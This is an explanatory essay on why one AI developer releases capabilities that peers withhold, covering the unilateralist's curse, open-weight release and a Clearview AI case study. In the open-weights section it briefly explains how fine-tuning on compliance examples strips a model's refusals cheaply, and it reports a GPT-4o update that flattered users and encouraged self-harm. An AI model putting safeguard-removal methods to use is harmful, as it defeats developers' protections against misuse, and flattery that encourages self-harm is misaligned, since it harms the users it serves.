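# When one AI developer releases what others have held back

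## What does it mean to hold back a capability, and what is the unilateralist's curse?

In May 2011 Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, said of facial recognition at a technology conference, "We actually built that technology and we withheld it" (quoted in Consumer Watchdog's *Should you believe what Eric Schmidt says, or what Google does?*). In 2017 a small start-up, Clearview AI, launched an app that identifies a stranger from a photograph by searching pictures copied from social media. Clearview went on to supply face search to law enforcement while Google and Meta still withheld theirs, as Allyn reported in *Why Silicon Valley hasn't released face search engines* (2023).

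Developers have since repeated this sequence with text generators, image generators, cloned voices, chatbots and, in 2026, models that are good at hacking. Someone declines to offer an ability, and someone else goes ahead. One explanation is the *unilateralist's curse*. When many well-meaning actors can each take a step alone, they take it too often, because the one who most underestimates the harm acts even if the others hold back. A rival explanation is that the actors wanted different things, or stood to gain different amounts.

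A *capability step* is the act of making an AI ability available in a new way, by launching a product, publishing a model or lifting a restriction. It need not involve new technology. Harvard's *How facial-recognition app poses threat to privacy, civil liberties* (2023) reports that Kashmir Hill, a New York Times reporter who wrote a book about Clearview, described the company's app as "an ethical breakthrough, not a technological one". *Withholding* means choosing not to take a capability step that one could take. The *first mover* is the actor who takes a step that at least one peer has withheld, and is therefore often not the first inventor.

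The definition of withholding doesn't specify a motive, because motives tend to be mixed and outsiders can rarely see them. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023), a survey of how developers had released generative models up to 2022, lists privacy, intellectual property, competition and fear of misuse among the reasons for keeping parts of a system back.

### Ways of holding back

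The quietest way to hold back a capability is to build it and never offer it. Engineers at Google and Facebook made tools that they said could identify any face, and neither company released them, according to IAPP's *Facebook, Google have unreleased biometrics capabilities*, a short notice of a New York Times report. The public learns of such a capability late, if at all, and usually from an executive's remark or from staff. Companies still hold back capabilities this way. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources to describe models inside Anthropic and OpenAI that some employees there do not want released.

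A developer can also publish a description of a model while withholding the model itself. Google did this with the text-to-image model Imagen, and its sister company DeepMind did it with the language model Gopher. Solaiman classes both as fully closed and notes that developers can hand-pick the sample outputs they show in such cases. But readers of a technical paper still learn more than that the model works. Solaiman lists a description of the training process among the materials that make *replication* easier, meaning independently building a model that matches the withheld one.

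Under *restricted access*, the developer offers a model only to users it has vetted. If the model stays on the developer's own servers, the developer can monitor how people use it and cut them off. A few people without approval may still get access, because approved users can share a login or a screen with friends. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, a mathematical model of release decisions, Commey (2026) singles out a temporary version called the "defender-first window", in which selected defenders get the model before everyone else. The window gives defenders an exclusive head start only if they put protections in place before the public release and before attackers find a substitute.

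Finally, a company can switch off something it already offers. Facebook shut down its facial recognition projects in 2021 (SiliconANGLE, 2023), and Meta took down the public demo of its language model Galactica within three days, after critics pointed to risks such as disinformation. By the time a company withdraws a feature, competitors have seen what it does and how people react to it.

Whether a developer has held back a capability depends on the kind of access in question, because the same company often grants one kind while withholding another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sets out seven levels of access, from models that no outsider can use, through apps and programming interfaces, to models that anyone can download together with their data and code. A developer that sells a chatbot worldwide but keeps the underlying model on its servers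 lets people use the model but not download it.

### Open weights, safeguards and staged release

A trained model consists largely of its *weights* or parameters, the numbers, adjusted during training, that turn an input into an output. A developer releases a model with *open weights* when it publishes those numbers for anyone to download, run and modify. This lets researchers and companies without hundreds of millions of dollars for training study and adapt a strong model, and it lets users run the model on their own machines without sending private data to anyone.

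Releasing a model's weights also changes what *safeguards* can do. Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring that a developer uses to stop people from misusing a model. Training teaches the model to refuse certain requests, filters are separate programs that check what goes in and what comes out, and monitoring means that the provider watches for suspicious use. Once the weights are on a user's computer, the provider sees nothing, and the user can leave the filters out. Removing the refusals is harder, but not very hard. The user trains the model a little further on examples of compliance, which is called fine-tuning. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) argues that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards. It adds that even when a model is built to resist thousands of steps of fine-tuning, the attack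 may take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

A developer also cannot take a model back once it has published the weights. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases from 2025. In April, the company updated GPT-4o, which runs on its own servers. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the old one. Later that year, it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which people now download more than three million times a month. OpenAI could not reverse that release in the same way. Hosting sites can delete their copies, which deters casual users, but anyone who has kept a copy can keep using and sharing it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) therefore treats publishing the weights as the point at which a developer's relationship to its model fundamentally changes.

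In a *staged release*, the developer tries to learn about misuse before reaching that point by publishing smaller or restricted versions first, then decides about the rest. OpenAI introduced many people to the idea in 2019, when it released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends staged or restricted release for models whose risks are tolerable only with added protections, and no release at all for models that cross a red line. Developers of open models seem to report little staged release. Casper and colleagues read the documentation of ten widely downloaded open-weight language models and found no mention of it.

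### The model behind the curse

The unilateralist's curse is related to a known problem with auctions. Each bidder estimates what an item is worth and the highest estimate wins, so the winner has probably paid too much. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) explains the problem by noting that every other bidder valued the item less. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) applies the idea to people who are trying to do good.

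Suppose that N actors can each take a step, and that its true value to everyone is V. If V is negative, the step does more harm than good. Nobody can observe V directly. Each actor sees V plus an *estimation error*, drawn at random and independently of everyone else's, and goes ahead if the sum is above zero. Call the chance that any one actor goes ahead p. Then all of them hold back with probability (1 − p)^N, and the chance that at least one acts is

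P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If a step has V = −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean zero and standard deviation 1, an actor goes ahead only if its error is greater than +1, which happens 16% of the time. With five such actors, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.84^5, or 58%. With ten it is 82%. V is measured in units of a typical error, so V = −1 describes a step whose harm is about as large as a typical mistake in judging it. The next table gives the chance that at least one actor takes the step when the harm is milder or worse.

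| True value of the step | One actor | Five actors | Ten actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| V = −0.5 | 31% | 84% | 98% |
| V = −1 | 16% | 58% | 82% |
| V = −2 | 2% | 11% | 21% |

So the curse is strongest for steps that are somewhat harmful and hard to judge. A small group will usually avoid a plainly disastrous step, but the risk grows with every actor who becomes able to take it. In the working-paper version of *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) prove that the probability of someone taking the step approaches certainty as the number of actors increases, unless there is a limit to how far anyone can misjudge the step and its harm exceeds that limit.

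The group rarely misses a good step. If V is +1, the five actors miss the benefit only when all of them are too pessimistic, which happens about once in 10,000 times. The group leans towards action even though none of its members does, because the outcome depends only on the highest estimate. Each actor is as likely to underestimate V as to overestimate it, but the most optimistic of five overestimates it by 1.16 on average. If the five decided by majority vote instead, they would approve the V = −1 step only about 3% of the time.

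Bostrom and colleagues suggest voting as one remedy under their *principle of conformity*, which says that someone who can act alone for the common good should become less willing to do so, by enough to cancel the group's bias toward acting. Actors who cannot confer can instead require a higher estimated value before they act. As with the winning bidder in an auction, an actor whose decision settles the matter has the most optimistic estimate and should lower it. If the true values of possible steps are spread around zero with a standard deviation of 1, two actors do best by going ahead only when their estimate exceeds 0.54, and four only when it exceeds 1. The curse is therefore a problem for naive actors, who don't make this adjustment, as the LessWrong post *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* also stresses.

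Bostrom and colleagues illustrate the idea with invented and historical cases. In one invented case, scientists accidentally create an airborne form of HIV, and one of them mentions it at a conference against the judgement of the rest. In another, twenty countries could each cool the planet by spraying sulfate particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide against it and one goes ahead. One historical case is The Progressive, an American magazine that pieced together and published the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb, which perhaps four governments had known and kept secret. Another is Thomas Austin, one of many people who could have released rabbits in Australia. He released a dozen or two in 1859, and they multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

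### What has to be true for the curse to apply

The model assumes that all the actors want the step to happen if and only if it is good for everyone, and that they disagree only about whether it is. Bostrom and colleagues define the common good broadly enough to cover fairness as well as welfare, but V must still be a single number that every actor is trying to estimate. If one developer puts privacy above catching criminals and another does the reverse, they could agree on every consequence of a release and still decide differently. They could also decide differently because one of them expects to make money from it. Even the historical cases fit the model imperfectly, since Austin is supposed to have looked forward to "a spot of hunting" and the editors of The Progressive objected to nuclear secrecy on principle.

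The errors also have to be independent. If five companies rely on the same study, they will be right or wrong together, and the chance that at least one takes the V = −1 step falls from 58% to 16%. AI developers read the same papers, hire one another's staff and watch one another's launches, so their errors probably overlap a good deal. Partial overlap weakens the effect but doesn't remove it. The 2013 paper concedes that real actors are unlikely to have independent information, and that accounting for this would require a far more complex model.

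The curse also requires that any one actor can take the step on behalf of everybody, with the same result whoever it is. Releasing open weights comes closest to meeting this requirement, since a single publication gives the whole world the model and nobody can undo it. A company that launches a product on its own servers reaches only its own customers and can stop. Bostrom and colleagues expect a milder form of the curse when the step is reversible, because harm can occur before anyone notices and undoing a mistake takes effort. Two developers also seldom take exactly the same step. One may release an image generator with strict filters and another a similar one with none, so V differs between them.

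N is also hard to count. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some people are unable to take a step only because they thought it a bad idea early on and never developed the means. A firm that considered face search in 2011 and refused to build it would not be counted in N, even though its refusal was also a judgement about V. Those still able to act may therefore be the more optimistic members of a larger group.

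## How could one tell the curse from different values or incentives?

Suppose five firms could each release a harmful tool, and four hold back while one goes ahead. Under the unilateralist's curse, the fifth firm went ahead because it misjudged the harm. But a lone release can happen just as often among firms that all judge the harm correctly.

Suppose all five firms know that the step in the earlier example has a true value of −1. They differ only in what they would gain privately, and each has a 16% chance of a gain large enough to act on. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.84^5, or 58%, the same as for five well-meaning firms with noisy estimates. The figures match because a private gain replaces the estimation error in the same calculation, as a difference in values could too.

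Nobody can diagnose the curse by counting who acted and who did not. Lewis (2018), in *Horsepox synthesis*, asked whether the laboratory synthesis of horsepox, a virus related to smallpox, was a case of the curse. He began with a case in which one scientist out of 100 pursues research that ought to be left alone. That scientist could be the most optimistic of the 100 or the one with the most to gain.

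Economists face the same problem when they study auctions. In a common-values auction, bidders are all estimating the same thing, such as how much usable wood a stand of timber holds, and each would learn something from a rival's estimate. These auctions produce the winner's curse. In a private-values auction, each bidder knows what the timber is worth to its own mill, whatever its rivals think, so there is no winner's curse. Haile, Hong and Shum (2004), in *Nonparametric Tests for Common Values in First-Price Sealed-Bid Auctions*, cite a proof that any common-values model predicts the same bids as some private-values model. They get around this by comparing auctions with different numbers of bidders. Beating many rivals is a stronger sign of having guessed too high than beating a few, so in a common-values auction a rational bidder marks down its estimate more when it has more rivals. In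 United States Forest Service timber sales, they found no evidence of common values when buyers paid by the unit, and mixed evidence when buyers paid a lump sum.

The auction method needs many similar auctions, and it assumes that bidders already correct for the winner's curse. AI releases are few and unlike one another, and the unilateralist's curse affects actors who don't correct for it. But the distinction between a different estimate of the harm and different values or incentives still applies. If a firm would have changed its mind on learning what its peers believed about the harm, its decision rested on an estimate.

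### What sharing estimates would change

Bostrom and colleagues note in the 2013 working paper that if the firms' errors are independent, the best joint estimate is the average of the individual ones. Averaging five estimates shrinks the typical error from 1 to 1/√5, or about 0.45. For a step with V = −1, sharing estimates therefore cuts the chance of a harmful release from 58% to about 1%, which is the chance that the average comes out above zero.

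Sharing estimates of harm has no effect when private gain drives the release, because the firms already agreed about the harm. When errors and private gains contribute equally to the differences between firms, sharing estimates helps only partly.

| What the firms differ in | Chance that at least one acts, deciding alone | Chance after sharing estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | 58% | 1% |
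| Private gain or values | 58% | 58% |
| Error and private gain equally | 58% | 37% |

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models an extreme case of the incentive problem. Two rivals race to deploy artificial general intelligence, a system able to do all the cognitive work that people do, and the winner takes nearly the whole prize. If the system proves unsafe, both suffer the same disaster, no matter who deployed it. The expected harm from the disaster is therefore the same whether a rival goes first or second, so it does not affect the choice between them.

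Suppose that deployment costs 10, that the system has an even chance of being safe, and that the winner takes everything. Going first then beats going second whenever the prize is worth more than 20, however much a disaster would cost. If a disaster would cost 100, deployment has a positive expected payoff only when the prize exceeds 120. For any prize between 20 and 120, both rivals race to deploy despite an expected loss, and a higher estimate of the disaster's cost would not stop them. This depends on Tan's assumption that if one rival waits, the other will deploy. If waiting could mean that nobody deploys, the disaster's cost would affect the choice.

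Tan also considers a developer that believes its own system is safer than its rival's. The worse the disaster it fears, the sooner it deploys, so that the less careful rival doesn't deploy first. Tan calls this the unilateralist's curse, but that treats two explanations, the curse and competition, as one, because nobody in the model of Bostrom and colleagues acts to beat a rival.

The remedies differ too. Firms that make honest mistakes can pool their information or vote. Firms that would profit from a harmful step need a different payoff, and Tan suggests making developers liable for unsafe deployment or having them share the prize. Liability may not deter someone who sincerely thinks the release is right and is willing to pay for it.

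### The vacated market

When firms that could release a capability withhold it, they may leave a *vacated market*, meaning demand that nobody is serving. Suppose a product would earn $100 million a year in total, and any firm selling it expects to lose $50 million through lawsuits and damage to its reputation. If five firms shared the market equally, each would earn $20 million and end up $30 million behind. If four stay out, the fifth can earn the full $100 million and end up $50 million ahead, so the other firms' restraint makes releasing the product profitable.

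A well-meaning firm should draw the opposite conclusion from the same restraint. Suppose the true values of possible steps are spread around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and the firm estimates this one at +1. Because its estimate is noisy, the firm should expect a true value of about +0.5 on that evidence alone. If it then learns that four equally well-informed peers each judged the step harmful, it should expect a value of about −0.5 and hold back.

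The refusals are evidence about V only if the peers were judging the harm to everyone. If they held back because they feared bad publicity or couldn't afford the computing bill, the firm has learned little about V and can reasonably trust its own estimate.

Financial economists have measured a reward of this kind in the stock market. *The price of sin* (Hong and Kacperczyk, 2009) studied American companies that produce alcohol, tobacco and gambling. Pension funds, universities and other institutions that answer to public opinion tend to avoid these shares, which keeps the price low for everyone else. Between 1965 and 2006 the shares earned about 2.5% a year more than comparable ones, even with tobacco left out. The economist Kenneth Arrow had made the same basic point about discrimination in hiring, arguing that an employer without the prejudice should be able to profit by hiring the people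 whom others refuse. Hong and Kacperczyk found that the extra return persisted because too few investors were willing to exploit it. But they attribute part of that return to the greater risk of lawsuits, so not all of it is a reward for ignoring a scruple.

The evidence for vacated markets in AI is more indirect. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to hundreds of language models. Roleplay, a category that includes interactive fiction, games and adult content, made up about 52% of the text that open-weight models processed. *State of AI* suggests that open-weight models attract roleplay users partly because these models have fewer content filter restrictions. Closed models' share of all roleplay fell from about 70% in May 2025 to 42% late in the year.

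That is what one would expect if users were leaving restricted models for permissive ones, but it doesn't show that filters caused the move. Open models were also improving quickly and often cost less. Closed models still served a large share of the demand, so their developers had left at most part of the market. The data come from one platform, and the authors work for OpenRouter and Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm.

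Releasing a model first can also be worth a lot of money because the advantage is brief. According to an analysis quoted by Willison (2026), developers recover a significant fraction of a leading model's training cost in the few months after its release, before competitors catch up and profit margins shrink. Each week of delay shortens that period. If competitors hold back, a developer that has released its model can charge high prices for longer.

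### Six questions to ask of a case

Each explanation implies something different about what the first mover believed, what it wanted and how it treated its peers' restraint. Six questions help tell the explanations apart.

1. Did the first mover expect less harm than its peers? The curse requires this. If the first mover expected just as much harm and still went ahead, it either cared less about that harm or had something to gain.

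2. Did it want the same outcome? If it weighed privacy against catching criminals differently from its peers, better forecasts would not have settled the matter.

3. Did it know of its peers' restraint and engage with their reasons? A first mover that knew nothing of the restraint had no chance to learn from it. One that knew, and answered the reasons, may have been mistaken but was at least treating the refusals as evidence. One that saw only a lack of competitors was responding to the vacated market.

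4. Would it have acted even on its peers' estimate of the harm? This comes closest to settling the matter. If the answer is yes, its more optimistic estimate made no difference to the decision, and the explanation lies in values or incentives.

5. Was the peers' restraint about harm, or about reputation, law or cost? A large company may hold back a product that is good for the public because a scandal would cost it more than the product would earn. A start-up that goes ahead then hasn't overruled anybody's judgement about harm.

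6. Did events bear out its judgement? Under the curse, first movers should tend to discover more harm than they expected. A first mover in pursuit of profit may have forecast the harm correctly.

A case from early nuclear physics shows how the evidence can point towards error rather than different values. In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could set off a chain reaction and an enormous explosion. According to Bostrom and colleagues, he first resolved to tell nobody, because he thought the discovery a threat to mankind. After war broke out he decided that disclosure was in the public interest, since the Germans were probably working on a bomb, and he confided in colleagues, which set off the British bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the weapon.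 His decision depended on whether he expected disclosure to do more harm or good, and by his own later judgement he estimated this wrongly. Rivalry also played a part, because he spoke out of fear that the Germans would build a bomb first.

### Why the answers blur

The prospect of gain can change what people believe. Suppose that each of the five firms unknowingly overrates the step by 0.5 because it would profit from it. Each firm sincerely says that it expects little harm and wants only what is good for everyone. The bias raises the chance that at least one firm acts on the V = −1 step from 58% to 84%. Sharing estimates lowers that chance to 13%, compared with 1% without the bias, because averaging cancels errors that point in different directions but not a bias that all the firms share. Bostrom and colleagues treat such optimism as separate from the curse, since even one firm acting alone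 would suffer from it. In a real case the two are hard to separate, because the first mover did expect less harm than its peers, but partly because of the money.

Stated motives are also weak evidence. A company that drops a product because of its legal costs can call the decision responsible, and a company that launches one for profit can say it is giving power to the public. Statements made before the decision are more informative than explanations given afterwards, as are internal documents and choices that cost the company money. The best evidence on the fourth question often comes later, when a first mover learns that the harm is greater than it expected and either stops or carries on.

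First movers can also argue that someone else would soon have done the same. Bartling and Özdemir (2023), in *The limits to moral erosion in markets*, call this the "replacement excuse" and ran experiments to see whether people use it to justify selfish choices. Their results are consistent with a clear social norm limiting its effect. The excuse may also be true. If a competitor was about to release the same capability, the first mover only brought the harm forward by a few weeks. One can check this afterwards against the lag between one actor withholding a capability and another making it available.

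Disagreement that survives discussion can still come from honest error, so a first mover that hears its peers out and goes ahead anyway may be acting in good faith. Bostrom and colleagues observe that disagreements often persist even after everyone has had a thorough briefing and a chance to deliberate. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that perfectly rational people who start from the same assumptions cannot go on disagreeing once each one's conclusion is common knowledge among them, but real developers start from different assumptions about how people will use a tool and how quickly society will adapt.

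### Has acting alone mostly been for the good?

Even if a case fits the curse, the world may still be better off when people act on their own judgement. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, lists people who defied those around them and whom many now admire, including Harriet Tubman, who led enslaved people to freedom, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands. The essay also quotes Bostrom and colleagues, who admit that if one were to "backtest" their principle of conformity on history, it is "not at all clear" that following it would have done good overall. In the 2013 version of their paper, they called it embarrassing that the principle seemed to require Galileo to obey the Church.

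Some of these examples have little to do with the curse. Tubman and the slaveholders had different goals, rather than different views on how to reach a shared one. A commenter on the essay similarly argues that the people who wanted to silence Galileo and Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, had different values or something to hide. Semmelweis is a better example, because he and his colleagues presumably all wanted their patients to live. But a hospital could try handwashing, count the deaths and stop if it didn't help, so a mistake would have done little harm.

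The examples are also a selective sample. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people may remember the successes because they were spectacular, even if failures were more common. In the 2013 version they add that luck may have played a part, since much of the past success of lone action may come from one large bet on science and innovation that many people joined and that happened to pay off. A long run of successes would then be weaker evidence than it seems that the next lone action will succeed.

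Even an unbiased record showing that lone action does more good than harm on average would not refute the curse, because the model predicts the same result when good and bad steps are equally common. With the same spread of true values as before, five well-meaning actors who each follow their own estimate produce an average result of +0.21 per opportunity, compared with zero if nobody ever acts, because they almost never miss a good step. The curse makes this result worse than the +0.36 they would produce by averaging their estimates first.

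The essay is more convincing about the pressures that already discourage people from acting alone, such as loyalty to friends, fear of punishment and the loss of funding or promotion. In the earlier calculation, four actors did best when each required an estimate above 1 before going ahead. If social pressure has already made them that cautious, asking for more caution will make the group miss good steps. Bostrom and colleagues accept this possibility but reply that the pressure to conform varies from field to field and may now be weak in science, which awards prizes for being first. An AI company that expects to earn back its costs in a few months also has strong reasons not to wait.

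Armstrong argues that institutions often deal with the curse before it does much damage. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials exist to catch the problem. A market economy likewise depends on entrepreneurs who pursue ideas that most people think worthless. The curse implies that each entrepreneur's idea will probably fail, but that is no reason to want fewer entrepreneurs. This defence of the market works best when the people who misjudge an idea bear the losses themselves. When a developer underestimates how often people will misuse its model, most of the harm falls on others.

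Armstrong makes exceptions for rare but extreme risks, for areas with weak regulation and for new technologies. His example of weak regulation is leaded petrol, which companies introduced in the 1920s, when governments were badly equipped to detect or control pollution. In 2016, he thought all three exceptions would apply to future AI but not to the AI of the time.

He also argues that large technology companies need to worry about the curse more than small ones. A large company can bring a product to so many people that it may become too popular to ban, whereas regulators can more easily remove a small company's product after release. This argument holds for a service that runs on the company's own servers, but not for open weights, which regulators cannot recall even by shutting down a small publisher.

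## Why did Clearview AI sell face search that Google and Facebook had held back?

Clearview AI began as the kind of small company that Armstrong expects regulators to deal with easily. Its few staff worked from home, and by early 2020 it had raised about $7 million. Google and Facebook, with far more money and engineers, had built similar tools but kept them from the public. Privacy regulators in Europe, Canada and Australia have since ruled that Clearview's product breaks their laws, yet American police forces still use it in 2026.

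### How face search works

A face search engine starts with a large collection of photos and a record of the web page where each one appeared. Software finds the faces and runs each through a neural network, which turns it into a list of numbers called a vector. Developers train the network on many pictures of each person, until pictures of the same person produce more similar vectors than pictures of different people do. When a user uploads a photo of a stranger, the software computes the face's vector and looks for the closest ones in the database. Clearview sorts similar vectors into "neighborhoods" and shows the user the photos in the matching one, with links to their sources, according to Kashmir Hill's *The Secretive Company That Might End Privacy as We Know It* (The New York Times, 2020), which exposed the company. The links often matter more than the photos, because the linked page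 may give the stranger's name.

A bigger database is more likely to contain the stranger, but it also contains more people who look like the stranger. If the software wrongly matches two different people once in a million comparisons, a search of 100,000 police mug shots would produce a false match about one time in ten, while a search of three billion photos would produce about 3,000 false matches. A stricter threshold removes most of these but also loses some true matches. Face search engines therefore list the closest faces first. If the right person isn't in the database, the top result is the person who looks most like them.

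Most of what Clearview needed to build face search was easy to get by 2016. Police had used face recognition since the early 2000s, though only on government pictures such as mug shots and driver's licence photos. Companies like Amazon offered software that could search any set of images a customer supplied, and Clearview's engineers built their own algorithm from academic papers.

The unusual part was the database, which Clearview filled by scraping, using a program to copy material from websites automatically. The program took faces from news sites, employment sites and social networks, including Facebook, YouTube, Twitter and Instagram, whose rules forbid scraping. The payment service Venmo was an early target. Its home page showed real transactions with the users' profile photos, and the scraper collected those photos every few seconds until it had millions of faces, Hill said in an interview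 with the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group.

### What Google and Facebook held back

In March 2011 Google was still planning to release a phone app that would identify people from a snapshot, but only if they had ticked a box to give permission. CNN's *Google making app that would identify peoples faces* quotes Hartmut Neven, who led the work, as saying that Google would bring out face recognition "once we have acceptable privacy models in place". By the end of May, Eric Schmidt had told a conference that Google had withheld the technology. CNN's *Google taking more cautious stance on privacy* (2011) quotes his warning that "an evil dictator could use that against you" and also attributes the decision to fear of a backlash.

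Google had reason to fear a privacy backlash. It had recently launched Buzz, a social network that exposed the people whom users emailed most, and in a settlement with the Federal Trade Commission it had agreed to reviews of its privacy practices. ITPro's *Google keeping face recognition under wraps over privacy criticisms* describes Schmidt citing the delay in releasing face recognition as proof that Google had listened to its critics. Soon after he discussed the delay at a conference, Google bought Pittsburgh Pattern Recognition, a face recognition firm, which Consumer Watchdog took as evidence that his words meant little. But the purchase doesn't show that Google planned to identify strangers, since the same software can sort a user's own photo album.

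Schmidt later told a Minnesota audience that the system had a 50 percent chance of identifying someone from a front-on shot if at least 13 pictures of that person were on the internet, according to the Star Tribune. He also expected somebody else to release such a tool. "Some company, by the way, is going to cross that line," he said in May 2011, as reported by Spak (2011), in *Google*. In the same speech he warned governments against foolish laws that might keep Google out of their countries.

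Facebook experimented for longer. As early as 2015, its staff had an app that recognised employees and those of their friends who had turned on face recognition, as the company confirmed to VentureBeat (2019). In early 2017 an engineer, Tommer Leyvand, strapped a smartphone to his baseball cap and looked at a colleague, and two seconds later the phone spoke the colleague's name. Such a device could help people who are blind or who cannot recognise faces. But Facebook's earlier use of face recognition, to suggest names for friends in photos, had already led to a lawsuit in Illinois that cost it $650 million. IAPP noted that in 2021 Andrew Bosworth, now Meta's chief technology officer, told staff that a tool for naming people at a dinner party was "hugely controversial" and that the public needed to debate it first.

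Clearview's product differed somewhat from what Google and Facebook had each held back. Google's planned app would have let anyone search, but only for people who had agreed to it. Clearview did not ask people's permission, and it let a narrower group of customers search for almost everyone.

### How Clearview found its customers

Hoan Ton-That, an Australian programmer, had made Facebook quizzes, an iPhone game and an app that put Donald Trump's hair on people's photos. In 2016 he met Richard Schwartz, a former aide to New York mayor Rudolph Giuliani, and they decided to go into face recognition together. Ton-That would build the product and Schwartz would use his contacts to sell it. "I was living on credit card debt," Ton-That told The New York Times. By the end of 2017 they had a working tool, then called Smartcheckr, but weren't sure who would buy it.

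Some people around the company had political aims. Charles Johnson, a far-right activist who was working with Ton-That, saw the technology as a way to "identify every illegal alien in the country", a source told HuffPost. One of its first uses was to look for left-wing infiltrators among people buying tickets to the DeploraBall, a party celebrating Trump's inauguration. The founders then cited that success in a pitch to the Hungarian government. They said they had tuned the tool to recognise people who worked with the Open Society Foundations, the charity of George Soros, whom Hungary's prime minister disliked. *Clearview AI's facial recognition technology designed for surveillance of marginalized groups* (O'Brien, 2025) also traces the product to political goals.

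Clearview was also willing to sell to almost anyone. In *Your Face Belongs to Us*, an interview with Hendrix (2023), Hill said that the company approached hotels and property firms, and that billionaires were among the first to try the app. Police became its main customers partly by chance. A security executive at a real estate company, who had once worked for the New York Police Department, tested the app and introduced the founders to his former colleagues.

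Clearview gave individual officers free 30-day trials, and those who liked the app asked their departments to buy it. In February 2019 the Indiana State Police used it to identify a gunman within 20 minutes from a bystander's video. He had no driver's licence and no adult arrest record, so a search of government photos would have missed him. The company says Indiana became its first paying customer. A licence could cost as little as $2,000 a year, while most comparable suppliers charged six figures, according to an article by Hill quoted in Pixel Envy's *The Facial Recognition Pandora’s Box Has Been Opened. Now What?*.

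A few backers were willing to take the risk of funding Clearview. Peter Thiel, an early investor in Facebook, put in $200,000 in 2017, and a small firm called Kirenaga Partners also invested early. To reassure police forces, Clearview obtained a legal memo from Paul Clement, a former United States solicitor general. Hill found the memo through a public records request and described it in a talk at UVA Law.

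Clearview hid its work from the public. Its website gave a Manhattan address that didn't exist, and its only listed employee, "John Good", was Ton-That under a false name. When Hill asked officers to run her photo, company representatives phoned them to ask whether they were talking to the media. Six months before her article, Clearview had shown the app to a group of Democratic state attorneys general at a Rolling Stones concert. Some called it creepy, but none opened an investigation, Hill said in The Markup's *Face Scanning and the Freedom to "Be Stupid In Public"* (2023).

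Her article appeared on 18 January 2020. By then Clearview claimed to have more than three billion images and said that over 600 law enforcement agencies had started using the app in the past year. In February hackers stole its client list, which included 2,200 law enforcement agencies as well as Walmart and the National Basketball Association, according to Fortune (2020). Apple then removed the app from its store for breaking its rules.

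### Was the breakthrough only ethical?

Hill found that the technology had become accessible enough for "marginal characters" to build a powerful tool. She had expected to find a technical mastermind who had beaten Google and Facebook. In her book, as quoted in C4DT's *Book Review*, she calls Clearview's achievement "ethical arbitrage". Arbitrage is profiting from a difference between two prices, and here the difference was in what Clearview and its larger peers would allow themselves to do.

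Facebook's prototype supports her argument. It worked in early 2017, before Clearview had finished its own product, and Facebook already had billions of photos with names attached. The comparison with Google is weaker, because a system that needed 13 pictures and still failed half the time in 2011 couldn't have done what police later did with a single frame of video. The six-year gap between Schmidt's statement and Clearview's product therefore reflects both restraint and progress in the technology.

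Clearview's engineering was also better than "marginal" suggests. Detectives told Hill that its software recognised people their older systems missed, including those in hats and glasses or facing away from the camera. Hill told Apple News that the algorithm ranked near the top when the company eventually sent it to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the American government laboratory that tests such software. But a good algorithm would have been of little use for identifying people whose faces weren't in the database, and any large technology company could have decided to scrape those faces.

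Companies elsewhere had identified strangers for their customers before Clearview did. Fortune (2016) described a Russian phone app that let people identify a stranger on a bus by taking a photo. Men were already using it to track women. Clearview broke a taboo that had held among large American companies.

### PimEyes and the general public

PimEyes, a website that two Polish hackers developed, sells face search to anyone. A visitor can upload a photo and see matching pictures for free, but must pay about $30 a month to learn where the pictures appeared. The subscription allows 25 searches a day. PimEyes tells customers to search only for their own faces, to find out what is online about them, but it has no technical check that they do.

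Hill tested it on colleagues who had agreed to take part. It identified one wearing a Covid mask and found another in a crowd around the basketball player LeBron James. Its database held roughly 2.5 billion photos, fewer than Clearview had when Hill exposed the company.

The people who use a public tool are harder to supervise than police officers, who have superiors. One regular user told Hill that he ran the faces of women in pornography through PimEyes to find their real names. When he tired of this, he searched for naked photos of his female Facebook friends. PimEyes lets people have their faces removed, which Hill thinks is an attempt to avoid being shut down. Its headquarters are in the United Arab Emirates, its legal services are in the Caribbean and its founder lives in Georgia, so a regulator would struggle to act against it.

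Clearview has held back from selling face search to the public, at least since its early trials with wealthy acquaintances, though PimEyes sold the public that service. Clearview later promised to stay out of this market, but it did so under legal pressure, so the promise isn't good evidence of what the company would have chosen freely.

### What happened when larger suppliers left in June 2020

On 8 June 2020, two weeks after a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd, IBM told Congress that it no longer offered general-purpose face recognition software. It objected to the technology's use for mass surveillance and racial profiling. Two days later Amazon announced it would stop police from using its Rekognition software for a year, a pause it later extended indefinitely. Microsoft followed on 11 June, saying it would not sell face recognition to American police departments until a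 national law governed its use.

Brad Smith, a senior Microsoft executive, announced the decision at a Washington Post event. He warned that if all the responsible companies ceded the market to those unwilling to take a stand, the result would not necessarily serve the country or its Black citizens well. He wanted a law that would bind every supplier, but Congress had still not passed one when Hill's book came out three years later.

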